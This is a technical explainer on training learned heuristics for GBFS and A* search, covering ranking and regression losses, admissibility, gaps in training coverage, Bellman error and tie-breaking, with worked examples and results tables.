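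A heuristic that ranks states correctly for GBFS can still mislead A*, even with equal costs. Suppose si is four moves from the start with h = 4, and t is one move from the start with h = 5. GBFS correctly takes si because its h is lower. A* adds the distance from the start, so it compares 4 + 4 = 8 with 1 + 5 = 6 and takes t. In the experiments of Chrestien and colleagues, heuristics trained for GBFS behaved erratically when A* used them.

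### Is ranking easier to learn?

Chrestien and colleagues argue that ranking is more relevant than regression and easier to learn, partly because many more heuristics solve it. Squared error has a single target, h*, while any heuristic that satisfies the inequalities gives a perfect ranking. They add that a strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling or cubing every score, preserves a perfect ranking.

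GBFS uses only the order of the scores, but A* also depends on their size. If h* is doubled on the graph from A to E, the f of B becomes 8 + 6 = 14 and the f of C becomes 2 + 16 = 18, so A* expands B first and returns the path of cost 11. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that two heuristics lead to the same A* search if the difference in h between any two states is the same for both. Adding a constant to every score therefore doesn't change the search, but multiplying every score by a constant may.

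For GBFS, all heuristics that put the states in the same order form a cone, much like the cones of cost vectors in linear problems, so doubling the scores keeps a heuristic in the same cone. For A*, two states swap order where the difference in their h values offsets the difference in their g values. That boundary generally doesn't pass through zero, so doubling the h values can move a heuristic across it.

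The ranking problem for A* still has many solutions, but Chrestien and colleagues only conjecture that this makes it easier than the regression problem. A formal comparison is difficult because h* can produce ties, in which case the solution to the regression problem doesn't solve the ranking problem.

Other planning researchers have used the same freedom differently. Wang and Trevizan (2025), in *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning*, require the better state to score lower by at least a set margin and weight each comparison by its importance. They also tried regression, which performed poorly. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) suggests a looser rule for states with the same parent. A state on the recorded plan should score no worse than its siblings, since they may be equally good, but strictly better than its parent, which is always further from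 the goal if moves have positive costs.

Dead ends are another argument for ranking over regression. No goal is reachable from a dead end, so its cost-to-goal is infinite. Regression needs a finite target, so people usually substitute a large number. If that number is 1,000 and the network currently predicts 10, the slope of the squared error is 2 × 990 = 1,980 in magnitude. An ordinary state with an error of 2 has a slope of only 4, so a few dead ends can dominate training. With the logistic loss, the slope for each pair is never more than 1 in magnitude, and a dead end only has to rank behind the states on the path.

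This is a good reason to avoid squared error when the training data include dead ends. But it doesn't apply to the regression loss that Chrestien and colleagues use for comparison, because that loss covers only states on solution paths, and a goal is reachable from all of those.

The third argument concerns the amount of data. Standard bounds from statistical learning theory suggest that the excess error falls roughly as follows, where n is the number of training states:

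- regression: √(ln n) / (√n − √(ln n))
- ranking: √(2 ln n) / n

The ranking formula has n in the denominator instead of √n because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. With 10,000 states, the √n formula gives 0.031 and the ranking formula gives 0.0004, so ranking appears to have an advantage of about 70 times.

However, comparing the two bounds adds less to the case for ranking than the other two arguments do. The ranking bound assumes that pairs are independent, but changing the score of one state changes every pair that contains it, and states from the same problem are also related. Chrestien and colleagues call the rates illustrative for this reason. Also, one formula bounds the squared error of a prediction and the other bounds the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a smaller number for ranking does not by itself mean a better search.

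### What ranking gives up

A heuristic trained to rank no longer estimates distance. Chrestien and colleagues show this on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent moves left or down from one corner to the opposite one. They trained a table of scores with the A* loss on a single solution, which goes left first. The agent's first move leads to one of two squares, both seven moves from the goal. The table gave −31.25 to the square on the solution path and 191.53 to the other. It gave 0 to the goal and −191.53 to a square four moves away from it.

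The search works well with these scores, but they don't measure how far a state is from the goal. A planner also can't compare them across problems or use them to bound how far a solution's cost is from optimal.

A heuristic sometimes has to rank another state ahead of the goal. In another graph from the appendix, a direct move to the goal costs 9, while a detour through a state B costs 1 + 1 = 2. GBFS finds the detour only if B has a lower score than the goal. Chrestien and colleagues conclude that no perfect ranking exists for GBFS on this graph. This is true if the goal must score 0 and scores, like distances, cannot be negative. If scores can be any numbers, giving B a 0, the goal a 1 and every other state a 2 produces a perfect ranking.

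### When the path must be provably cheapest

Some searches that use learned heuristics find optimal solutions most of the time. *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Rubik's Cubes* (2025) reports optimal solutions for more than 98% of the 3 × 3 × 3 cubes tested. The method combines a neural estimate of distance with beam search, which keeps only a limited number of promising states at each step. For a new cube, though, the method can't show whether its solution is optimal.

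A perfect ranking doesn't solve this problem, because checking its inequalities requires already knowing an optimal path. Admissibility, h ≤ h*, is more useful here because it applies to each state separately.

So the error has to be one-sided. Squared error doesn't encourage this, even if all the training targets are admissible, because a network fitted to them will be above them at some states and below them at others. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues, 2024) models the prediction with a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at a known admissible estimate. This prevents predictions below the known estimate, but does not prevent overestimates of the true cost.

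Sahay's hundredfold penalty on overestimates changes the loss itself. For example, suppose a network can't distinguish between two equally common states with costs of 4 and 6. With squared error, it learns to predict h = 5. With the asymmetric loss, it minimises (6 − h)² + 100(h − 4)², which gives h = 406/101 ≈ 4.02. The overestimate for the state with cost 4 shrinks from 1 to about 0.02 but doesn't disappear.

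Sahay lowers the predictions further by training the network on its own estimates one move ahead and subtracting 0.1 from each target. If the network could match its targets exactly and started from an admissible heuristic, its estimates would remain admissible throughout training. Real networks can't match their targets exactly, so Sahay also needs the safety margin, which is set to the largest overestimate on a validation set.

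These results are for A* on three puzzles. Lights Out is a grid of lights where pressing one switches it and its neighbours, and the 8-puzzle is a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle. The simple heuristics are the number of lit cells divided by five and rounded up, the total distance of the tiles from their goal positions, and zero.

| Puzzle | Heuristic | Tested states with no overestimate | Share solved | Average expansions |
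|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 Lights Out | Simple | 100% | 100% | 495.5 |
| | Squared error | 100% | 100% | 205.7 |
| | Sahay's method | 100% | 100% | 329.3 |
| 8-puzzle | Simple | 100% | 100% | 17.5 |
| | Squared error | 66% | 100% | 11.7 |
| | Sahay's method | 100% | 100% | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube | Simple | 100% | 2% | 735.0 |
| | Squared error | 76% | 74% | 141.7 |
| | Sahay's method | 100% | 58% | 212.3 |

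Sahay's method improves on the simple heuristics, but the networks trained with squared error needed fewer expansions on all three puzzles and lost very little in solution quality. On the 8-puzzle, the squared-error network overestimated 34% of the tested states, yet every path that A* found with it was optimal. On the cube, the paths were on average 0.03% longer than the reference paths. Admissibility guarantees optimal paths, but A* can often find them without it. This guarantee is the reason to accept the extra expansions of Sahay's method, so it matters whether the method provides it.

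### What "empirically admissible" means

Sahay calls the heuristics empirically admissible, meaning that tests found no overestimates, which is weaker than a proof that there are none. On Lights Out, the squared-error network also had no overestimates in a sample of 10,000 scrambles. But the puzzle has only 512 states, and when Sahay checked all of them, the squared-error network overestimated 69 (13.48%). The sample should have included many of these states, so the two checks may have used differently trained networks. The network trained with Sahay's own method overestimated none of the 512 states, which proves that it is admissible on that puzzle.

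The evidence for the cube is weaker. The exact distances weren't available, so Sahay used the scramble depth d instead, which is the number of random moves used to mix up the cube. Some of those moves may cancel out, so the true distance h* can be less than d. If ten random moves leave the cube four moves from solved, a prediction of 8 is too high by 4, but it still passes the test because it is below 10.

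The safety margin has the same problem, since it is the largest value of h − d on the validation set. Because d is at least h*, h − d is at most the true overestimate, h − h*. The margin may therefore be too small, so Sahay is wrong to call it conservative. On the cube, the results were identical with and without the margin, which suggests that the measured margin was zero. Sahay counts about 3.7 million states for the 2 × 2 cube, few enough to calculate every exact distance with an exhaustive search.

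Even a test against exact costs cannot rule out overestimates if it covers only a sample of states. If 10,000 independently sampled states include no overestimates, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000 for states sampled the same way. For the standard Rubik's Cube, that would still allow up to about 10¹⁶ overestimated states.

### Checking every entry

Futuhi and Sturtevant avoid sampling by training on pattern databases. A pattern database stores exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as a Rubik's Cube on which only the corners matter. Any solution to the full cube also solves the corners, so the stored distance is never more than the true distance for the full cube. The network is trained to compress the corner database, which has 88 million entries. A computer can check every entry, and if the network's estimate never exceeds the stored distance, the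 network is admissible for the whole cube.

Their network treats each possible distance k as a class and predicts its probability p(k). The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, −log p(h*), where h* is now the stored distance. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't distinguish between guesses that are too high and too low. Futuhi and Sturtevant's cross-entropy admissibility (CEA) loss is

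−log( Σ (k/h*)^β p(k) ) − η log p(h*)

where the sum covers only distances k from 1 to h*. Probability on lower distances earns partial credit, and probability on higher ones earns none. A larger β favours estimates close to h*, and the small second term, with weight η, favours the exact value.

Suppose the correct distance is 8 and two networks each give it a probability of 0.4. One puts the remaining 0.6 on 7, and the other puts it on 9. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both. With β = 1, the main term of the CEA loss is −log(0.4 + 0.6 × 7/8) = 0.08 for the network that underestimates and 0.92 for the one that overestimates.

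The table compares the two losses on three databases for the 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The last two columns show the average estimate, and higher values give A* more guidance. A compressed database about the same size as the network merges groups of entries and keeps the lowest value in each group, so it never overestimates.

| Database | Overestimates, cross-entropy | Overestimates, CEA | Average estimate, CEA network | Average estimate, compressed database |
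|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 0.2% | 0.00003% | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 1.4% | 0.002% | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 9% | 0.009% | 6.92 | 6.68 |

The CEA loss cuts overestimates by a factor of roughly 700 to 7,000 on these databases. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner network as fully admissible, but the rate they report corresponds to overestimates in about 26 of the 88 million entries. For the seven edges, it corresponds to about 10,000 entries. These networks therefore don't give A* a strict guarantee of optimal solutions, but the effect on solution length is limited. Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound for A* implies that if no estimate is more than one move too high, no solution is more than one move too long. Since the check covers every entry, one could make the heuristic admissible by storing the few overestimated entries in a separate list and correcting them.

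### Admissible whatever the network predicts

Another approach is to give the network a task in which every possible output gives an admissible estimate. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) start with several simplified versions of a planning problem. Each version gives an admissible estimate, but adding the estimates could count the same action more than once. Cost partitioning prevents this by splitting each action's cost among the simplified problems.

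The sum is then admissible because an optimal plan for the full problem also solves every simplified problem. Each estimate is therefore at most the plan's cost under that problem's share of the action costs. These shares add up to the original costs, so the estimates add up to at most the plan's full cost, h*.

The network only sets the shares. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns any scores into positive fractions that sum to one, so even an untrained network would produce an admissible heuristic. Training errors can slow A* but can't make it return a worse plan.

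Using the network made A* slower. With the best version of the network, A* solved 137 of 348 problems, compared with 285 with the strongest standard way of splitting costs. It expanded fewer states than a simpler method on most of the problems that both solved, but evaluating each state took longer. Most of that time was spent preparing the network's inputs and calculating the simplified estimates, and only about 3% on the network's predictions.

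The loss in this method is still a surrogate. Barral and colleagues train the network to imitate the shares that give the highest possible estimate, and they note that other shares can also give a good estimate. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) uses search performance as the training signal. A language model writes programs that choose which parts of a problem to keep in each simplified version. An evolutionary procedure runs A* with each program's choices and scores the program by the number of expansions and the search time. The procedure needs no gradients, so it works even though the score is not a smooth function of the program.

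Cost partitioning again makes the heuristic admissible whichever parts a program keeps. The resulting programs solved at least as many problems as the best standard method in four of seven planning domains. They also evaluated each state substantially faster than the strongest of the standard methods.

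## How can a heuristic with zero training loss mislead the search?

Researchers usually train heuristics on solved problems. A solver finds an optimal plan for each training problem, and every state along the plan becomes a training example, labelled with its cost-to-goal. The labels require no extra solving, because the remainder of an optimal plan is also optimal. If the plan has a total cost of 30 and the actions leading to a state have a cost of 12, that state's label is 18. In *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, Chen and Thiébaux (2024) describe fitting a network to these labels by mean squared error as "simple but naive".

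An optimal plan never enters a dead end or takes a detour, so a training set built from such plans contains no examples of either. Zero loss means that the scores along the plans are exact, but it doesn't constrain the scores of other states. Most states on an open list are off the plans. For example, each position of a Rubik's Cube allows 12 quarter turns, so after the first expansion the list may hold one state on the plan and 11 off it.

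### A side branch of untrained states

Suppose the optimal path runs from s0 through s1 and s2 to the goal, s3, and every move costs 1. The heuristic gives these states 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are their true costs to the goal. A side branch of 1,000 states, b1 to b1000, also starts at s0. Each state in it leads only to the next, and none leads to the goal. The training set includes none of these states, and the heuristic happens to give each one 0.5.

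GBFS expands s0, which puts s1 (h = 2) and b1 (h = 0.5) on the open list. It then expands b1, b2 and so on to the end of the branch before it expands s1. The search takes 1,003 expansions when three would be enough. If the branch were endless, GBFS would never reach s1.

A* does much better:

| Expansion | State | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s0 | b1: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5; s1: 1 + 2 = 3 |
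| 2 | b1 | b2: 2 + 0.5 = 2.5; s1: 3 |
| 3 | b2 | s1: 3; b3: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 4 | s1 | s2: 2 + 1 = 3; b3: 3.5 |
| 5 | s2 | s3: 3 + 0 = 3; b3: 3.5 |

Each step down the branch adds 1 to g, so A* goes only two states deep before a solution through the branch looks longer than the path. This protection is weaker on longer problems. With an optimal path of 20 moves, A* would go 19 states deep. If every state in the branch had two successors, A* would waste 524,287 expansions.

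If the network had given the branch states a score of 5, both algorithms would have gone straight to the goal. The training loss would still have been zero, so it can't be used to tell a perfect ranking from a heuristic that makes GBFS expand 1,000 useless states.

Chrestien and colleagues make the same criticism of regression. They write that even with zero loss the search "can be arbitrarily inefficient" if states off the path score lower than every state on it. But a weaker condition is enough. The branch's score of 0.5 is above the goal's score of 0 but below the score of s1, the state b1 competes with.

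The problem comes from the choice of training states and can also occur with other losses than squared error. Chrestien and colleagues also tried a ranking loss that compares only successive states on the path. This loss would not reveal the problem either, because the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 are in the right order. Their main ranking loss also covers states one move off the path, so it would penalise b1 for scoring lower than s1.

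Chen and Thiébaux compare two heuristics that both have zero loss on the same optimal plan. The first, trained to predict cost-to-goal, is exact for states on the plan but misleading for states just off it. The second, trained to rank states, gets their distances to the goal wrong but their order right. Greedy best-first search (GBFS) finds a plan in linear time with the ranking heuristic but not with the cost-to-goal heuristic.

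Chen and Thiébaux's ranking loss leaves a smaller gap by letting a state on the plan tie with its siblings. Suppose b1 scores 2, the same as s1, and the rest of the branch still scores 0.5. The loss is zero, but if GBFS happens to expand b1 first, it will expand the other 999 branch states before s1. A perfect ranking rules out such ties, so the search never leaves the path on the training problem. On a new problem, a single wrong expansion can take the search two moves off the path, where neither ranking loss had any training examples.

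### Zero Bellman error, large value error

The same gap is more serious when the training labels are themselves estimates, as they often are in reinforcement learning. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The true value equals the immediate reward r plus γ times the value of what comes next. The Bellman error is the amount by which an estimate violates this equation:

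Bellman error = Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. If the outcome is random, the part in brackets is an average. The value error is the difference between Q(s, a) and the true value. People can rarely measure the value error, because they don't know the true values, but they can estimate the Bellman error from recorded transitions, so it is a convenient surrogate.

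If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, so is the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this guarantee can fail when a single transition is missing. In their example, s0 leads to s1 and every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero. The data contain only the transition from s0 to s1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network estimates 90 for s0 and 100 for s1. Then

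Bellman error at s0 = 90 − (0 + 0.9 × 100) = 0

but the value error at s0 is 90. Estimates of 900 and 1,000 would also give a Bellman error of zero, so the value error can be as large as one likes. The reverse can happen too. With estimates of 0 for s0 and −100 for s1, the value at s0 is exactly right but the Bellman error is 90.

In the side-branch example, only the scores outside the training set were wrong. Here even the recorded state has the wrong value, because its target depends on the estimate for s1, which the data doesn't constrain. If s1 led back to itself and the data included that transition, the Bellman error there would be 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10, and training could correct the estimate.

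Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern on simulated robots. They estimated the value of a fixed policy from data that either the policy itself or noisier versions of it had collected. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, lowers the squared Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, treats the estimate for the next state as a fixed target and updates that target only periodically. These are the results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, with value error as a percentage of the average true value:

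| Method | Data from | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | The policy itself | 0.96 | 3% |
| Residual minimisation | The noisiest version | 0.09 | 50% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The policy itself | 38.96 | 3% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | The noisiest version | 144.04 | 25% |

Residual minimisation had a Bellman error about ten times lower on the noisiest data than on the policy's own data, but its value error was much higher. On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had 1,600 times the Bellman error of residual minimisation but half its value error.

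Even with complete data, a small Bellman error can accompany a large value error. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is only 1. A uniform error like this would not change a greedy policy's choices.

### The search determines which states matter

Greedy best-first search (GBFS) expands the state with the lowest score on its list, so gaps in the training data do more harm than they would if it picked states at random. If 1% of the states on the list mistakenly have scores that are far too low, GBFS expands those first. Their successors then join the list and may have similar errors, because successors are often similar to the states they came from.

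Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Step Updates* that states with low scores are much more common in a search than in a random sample, most of all in greedy best-first search (GBFS). A region where the heuristic is far below the true cost is called a depression region. These regions are often small and hard to find by random sampling, so they may add little to the average training loss.

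Hadar and colleagues give an example from the 35-tile sliding puzzle, on a 6 × 6 board. In one state, all but six tiles are in place, and a network trained on randomly sampled states estimated that 3.1 moves remained. Three moves would indeed fix the three misplaced tiles at the lower right. But tiles 1, 2 and 7 are also out of order in the opposite corner. The empty square needs at least 7 moves to reach that corner and another 10 to reach its final position, so the solution takes at least 17 moves. Networks trained on states from searches gave estimates between 14.6 and 16.3, which are still too low but much closer.

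### Compounding error in imitation learning

Imitation learning has a similar problem. A program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, it learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. When the program later acts by itself, its actions determine which states it encounters. One mistake can put it in a state that the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

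Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the program errs with probability ε on the expert's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. When T is 100 and ε is 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes. The expected number would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps, and about 4.9 if every action after the first mistake were also wrong.

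Search fits this description quite closely. *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Scherer, 2017) treats each expansion as an action that costs 1, so the total cost is the search effort. A wrong expansion changes the open list and therefore the choices that follow. But a mistake is easier to recover from in search than in driving, because the right state stays on the list. The harm is the number of expansions before the search expands that state, which in the side-branch example was 1,000 for GBFS and two for A*.

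Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for programs that are accurate on the states they visit themselves. Accuracy on the expert's states isn't enough for this bound. If a program's error rate on its own states is ε, and no single mistake adds more than u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and the numbers above, that is 0.5.

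*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that the loss can grow linearly with the length of the task, rather than with T², even when the program learns from recordings alone. The result requires a logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert, a single policy shared across all steps, and a family of models that contains the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the error of behaviour cloning did grow strongly with task length in its experiments, and suggests that misspecified models may be a more fundamental cause than limited data. Learned heuristics are often misspecified. For example, Chen and Thiébaux note that graph neural networks, a common choice for planning, can't represent the features needed in some domains.

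### Adding the neighbours of the path

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to run the program, record what the expert would have done in each state the program visited, add these answers to the training set, and train again. For a heuristic, the expert is a solver, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation its answers require.

The easiest states to add to the training set are the neighbours of the solution path. A 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube has about 200 of them. A ranking loss needs no labels for these states, but a regression loss needs the cost-to-goal of each one. Chrestien and colleagues object that finding these values greatly increases the computation needed to build the training set. In the Rubik's Cube example, the solver would have to solve about 200 more problems, one from each neighbour.

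This may be practical if the training problems are small. In Chen and Thiébaux's experiments, the median time to find an optimal training plan was under a second, although a few plans took more than a minute. But the number of states grows quickly with distance from the path. About 2,000 states are two moves off the same Rubik's Cube solution.

When the whole graph fits in memory, running Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm backwards from the goal labels every state with its exact cost-to-goal. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this to train heuristics for a robot on maps of 200 × 200 cells. Their method, SAIL, runs searches that mix the learner's choices with those of an oracle that uses these costs. It then samples states from the searches and trains the network on them with a squared-error loss.

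The table compares SAIL with supervised learning trained on states from the oracle's own searches. It shows the normalised search cost on five of the eight kinds of map. Lower is better, and 1 is the worst result. A bugtrap is a pocket-shaped obstacle where a greedy search gets stuck.

| Map | States from the learner's searches (SAIL) | States from the oracle's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating gaps | 0.039 | 0.432 |
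| Shifting gaps | 0.104 | 0.464 |
| Mazes | 0.103 | 0.238 |
| Forest | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Multiple bugtraps | 0.479 | 0.480 |

SAIL had the lower cost on all eight kinds of map, but its advantage ranged from a factor of eleven to almost nothing. These results suggest that squared error can work well when the training states resemble those in the search. However, SAIL needs complete maps during training, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the quality of the path it finds.

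### Training on states from the search

A Rubik's Cube has too many states to label them all. DeepCubeA, an earlier system for such puzzles, labels a random sample. For each sampled state, it adds the cost of each possible move to the network's current estimate for the resulting state, and uses the lowest total as the label. This requires no solver, but the sampled states are distributed differently from those encountered in a search.

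Hadar and colleagues start from the same random states but run a short search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions from each one, guided by the current network. Every state in the search becomes a training example. To label it, they add the path cost from that state to each state at the edge of the search to the network's estimate there, and take the lowest total. In one of their examples, the goal is three moves from a state whose best successor has an estimate of 5. The one-step label is 1 + 5 = 6, while a search that reaches the goal gives the correct label of 3.

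To separate the effect of the states from that of the labels, they also tested a version that takes its states from the searches but keeps the one-step labels. All versions used the same network. On the Rubik's Cube, when the search expanded one state at a time, the network trained on random states solved 68.8% of the test problems within ten minutes, and every other version solved substantially more. The random-state network also generated about a hundred times as many states as the networks trained on search states with one-step labels. Those networks also did better than the ones with longer-range labels, so on this puzzle the improvement came from changing the training states.

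The labels mattered more on a 7 × 7 version of Lights Out, where the random-state network solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of the problems, depending on how many states the search expanded at a time. Adding search states helped, and adding the longer-range labels usually helped further. On the sliding puzzle, nearly every version solved nearly every problem, but the random-state network generated many more states when the search expanded one state at a time.

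Longer searches during training were not always better. On the Rubik's Cube, some networks trained with 100 expansions failed on problems that networks trained with ten could solve. Hadar and colleagues suggest that long searches can introduce approximation errors or make the network overfit to particular deep paths. Training was also slow, taking 10 to 12 days for each network on the cube.

The labels at the edge of each search are still the network's own estimates, so a low loss on them has the same weakness as a low Bellman error. However, including more of the states that a search visits leaves fewer of those estimates unconstrained.

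### Supervising dead ends

Training can also include explicit examples of failure. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) train a network on states from weighted A*, which sorts by g + wh with w = 2. When a move leads to a state with no available action, the network learns a fixed penalty for that move.

They tested this component by training five networks with it and five without. The table shows the average share of test problems solved, with standard deviations, when the program always takes the action that the network scores best and does not search:

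| Domain | With dead-end supervision | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 97% ± 4 | 72% ± 21 |
| Miconic | 96% ± 9 | 84% ± 15 |
| Ferry | 92% ± 9 | 83% ± 11 |
| Transport | 85% ± 15 | 76% ± 11 |
| Rovers | 26% ± 4 | 24% ± 5 |
| Sokoban | 16% ± 3 | 15% ± 1 |
| Blocksworld | 83% ± 24 | 89% ± 16 |
| Satellite | 44% ± 10 | 53% ± 6 |
| Floortile | 19% ± 5 | 29% ± 6 |
| Childsnack | 33% ± 15 | 53% ± 12 |

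The average share of problems solved across the ten domains was 59.1% with the supervision and 57.8% without it. Aichmüller and colleagues say the effect is small because few of these domains have dead ends. In Blocksworld, Ferry, Miconic and Transport, some action is always available, so there is nothing to penalise. The differences of 6 to 12 points in those four domains are probably chance variation between training runs.

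The largest drop is in Spanner, where dead ends are common. A worker walks along a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and cannot go back for any left behind. The 20-point rise in Childsnack is harder to explain.

The definition of a dead end also excludes many unsolvable states. In Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes to target squares, a box stuck in the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable even though the worker can still move. Such a state gets no direct penalty, which may be one reason the supervision made almost no difference in Sokoban.

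A heuristic trained on searched states can also mislead the search when the test problems are much larger than the training problems. Aichmüller and colleagues trained on Blocksworld problems with at most 29 blocks and tested on problems with up to 488. By the end of training in most domains, the search expanded few states beyond those on its solution path, but this efficiency did not fully carry over to the larger problems. In Spanner, their selected network solved every test problem when used to choose the best-scoring action at each step, but only 27% when used to guide weighted A*.

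They attribute this partly to the huge number of actions available in the larger problems. They also say the network is better at ordering the actions within a state than at comparing states from different parts of the open list. Choosing one action at a time requires only the first ability, while weighted A* requires both. In Sokoban, where the program needs to back out of mistakes, the search raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 32%.

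## What goes wrong when many solutions are equally good?

When a problem has many optimal solutions, A* can do far more work than necessary even if its heuristic is exact at every state. In the 5 × 5 grid of Chrestien and colleagues, for example, an agent crossing from corner to corner needs four moves left and four moves down, in any order, each with a cost of 1. That gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 optimal paths, and every cell is on at least one of them.

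Suppose h equals the exact cost-to-goal h*. A cell that is g moves from the start is 8 − g moves from the goal, so f = g + (8 − g) = 8 at all 25 cells. A* sorts by f, so the number of expansions depends entirely on how it breaks ties:

| Tied cell that A* takes first | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Lowest h | 8 |
| Most recently generated | 8 |
| Earliest generated | 24 |
| Highest h | 24 |

With the first two rules, A* follows a single path to the goal. With the other two, it works through the grid layer by layer and expands every cell except the goal. Some versions of A* always take a goal first when it is tied with other states, which reduces the number of expanded cells from 24 to 23.

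On a larger grid with n moves in each direction, the best case is 2n expansions and the worst is (n + 1)² − 1 = n² + 2n. For n = 100, these are 200 and 10,200. The gap can also be exponential. Suppose a robot has 20 one-action jobs and can do them in any order. Every set of finished jobs is a state on some optimal path, so A* with h* may need as few as 20 expansions or as many as 1,048,575.

### Choosing among tied states

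When states tie on f, A\* usually expands the one with the lowest h first. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* proves that if h is exact and all moves cost the same, no other tie-breaking rule needs fewer expansions. Expanding the state with the highest h first needs the most.

This guarantee fails when moves have different costs, because the state with the lowest remaining cost can still be many moves from the goal. Suppose two paths each cost 200. The first starts with a move of cost 100, followed by 100 moves of cost 1. The second has a move of cost 1 and then a move of cost 199. After expanding the start, the search must choose between a state with h* = 100 and one with h* = 199. The usual rule picks the state with the lower h*, which needs 100 more expansions, while the other needs only one.

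If some actions have zero cost, many states can have the same h* as well as the same f, and the rule can't separate them. In *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A\* Algorithm*, Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt give a rule that always leads to the fewest expansions when h is consistent, meaning that no move lowers h by more than the move's cost. Their rule breaks ties by g plus the exact remaining cost. It adds a tiny amount to the cost of every action when calculating the remaining cost, but not when calculating g. This picks a tied state with the fewest steps left on an optimal path, but it requires exact costs-to-goal for the modified problem, which are usually as hard to find as the original solution.

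Inexact heuristics cause further problems. *Expansion Counts* gives an example on a grid with walls, where h is the distance to the goal ignoring the walls. One branch leads to the goal and the other into a dead-end pocket, but every open cell has the same f. The first cells of the two branches also have the same h, so a second rule has to decide between them. The search makes 10 expansions if it takes the earlier cell and 27 if it takes the later one. Reflecting the grid across its diagonal reverses these results.

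Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, measured the effect on 1,104 problems from planning competitions. They ran A* for up to five minutes per problem with LM-cut, a standard admissible heuristic, and changed only the tie-breaking rule:

| Rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Earliest generated | 443 |
| Random | 449 |
| Most recently generated | 558 |
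| Lowest h, then earliest generated | 558 |
| Lowest h, then most recently generated | 565 |

The best and worst rules differ by 122 problems, even though the heuristic is the same. Ties matter this much because, in many of these problems, nearly all the states that A* might expand have an f equal to the optimal cost. Taking the most recent state works about as well as taking the one with the lowest h because, with an admissible heuristic of this kind, a new state with the same f as its parent usually has a lower h.

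### Almost perfect heuristics

A tie-breaking rule can help only if the states are tied, and a slight underestimate can break the ties and force A* to expand states it could have skipped. Suppose h is h* − 1 at every cell of the 5 × 5 grid except the goal, where it is 0. Then f is 7 at 24 cells and 8 at the goal, so A* must expand all 24 before it selects the goal, whatever the tie-breaking rule. Subtracting 1 from h* at the goal too would have kept all the cells tied and left the search the same as with h*.

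The direction of a small error matters as much as its size:

| Heuristic | f at a cell | Expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99h* | 8 − 0.01h* | 24 |
| h* | 8 | 8 to 24 |
| 1.01h* | 8 + 0.01h* | 8 |

The first and last heuristics have the same squared error. The first makes cells near the start look slightly better than the goal, so A* expands everything. The last makes cells nearer the goal look better, so A* goes straight to the goal under any tie-breaking rule. The last heuristic is not admissible, but the path is still optimal because every path on this grid costs 8. In other problems with whole-number costs, overestimates below 1 also keep the path optimal, because Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound limits the excess cost to less than 1.

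Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied how underestimates affect search on standard planning problems. Their heuristic, which they call almost perfect, is h* − c, or 0 where that would be negative. They counted only the states whose f is strictly below the optimal cost. A* must expand all of these to be sure that no cheaper plan exists, so no tie-breaking rule can reduce the count.

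One of their domains is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. The balls can go in any order and in any pairs, so there are many optimal plans. Helmert and Röger (2007) give these counts for h* − 1 in an earlier version of the paper:

| Balls | Actions in an optimal plan | Compulsory expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 |
| 6 | 17 | 925 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 |
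| 12 | 35 | 188,413 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 |

For an even number of balls, an error of 1 forces A* to expand about half of all reachable states. With an error of 3, it has to expand nearly all of them, so the heuristic offers almost no advantage over a search without one.

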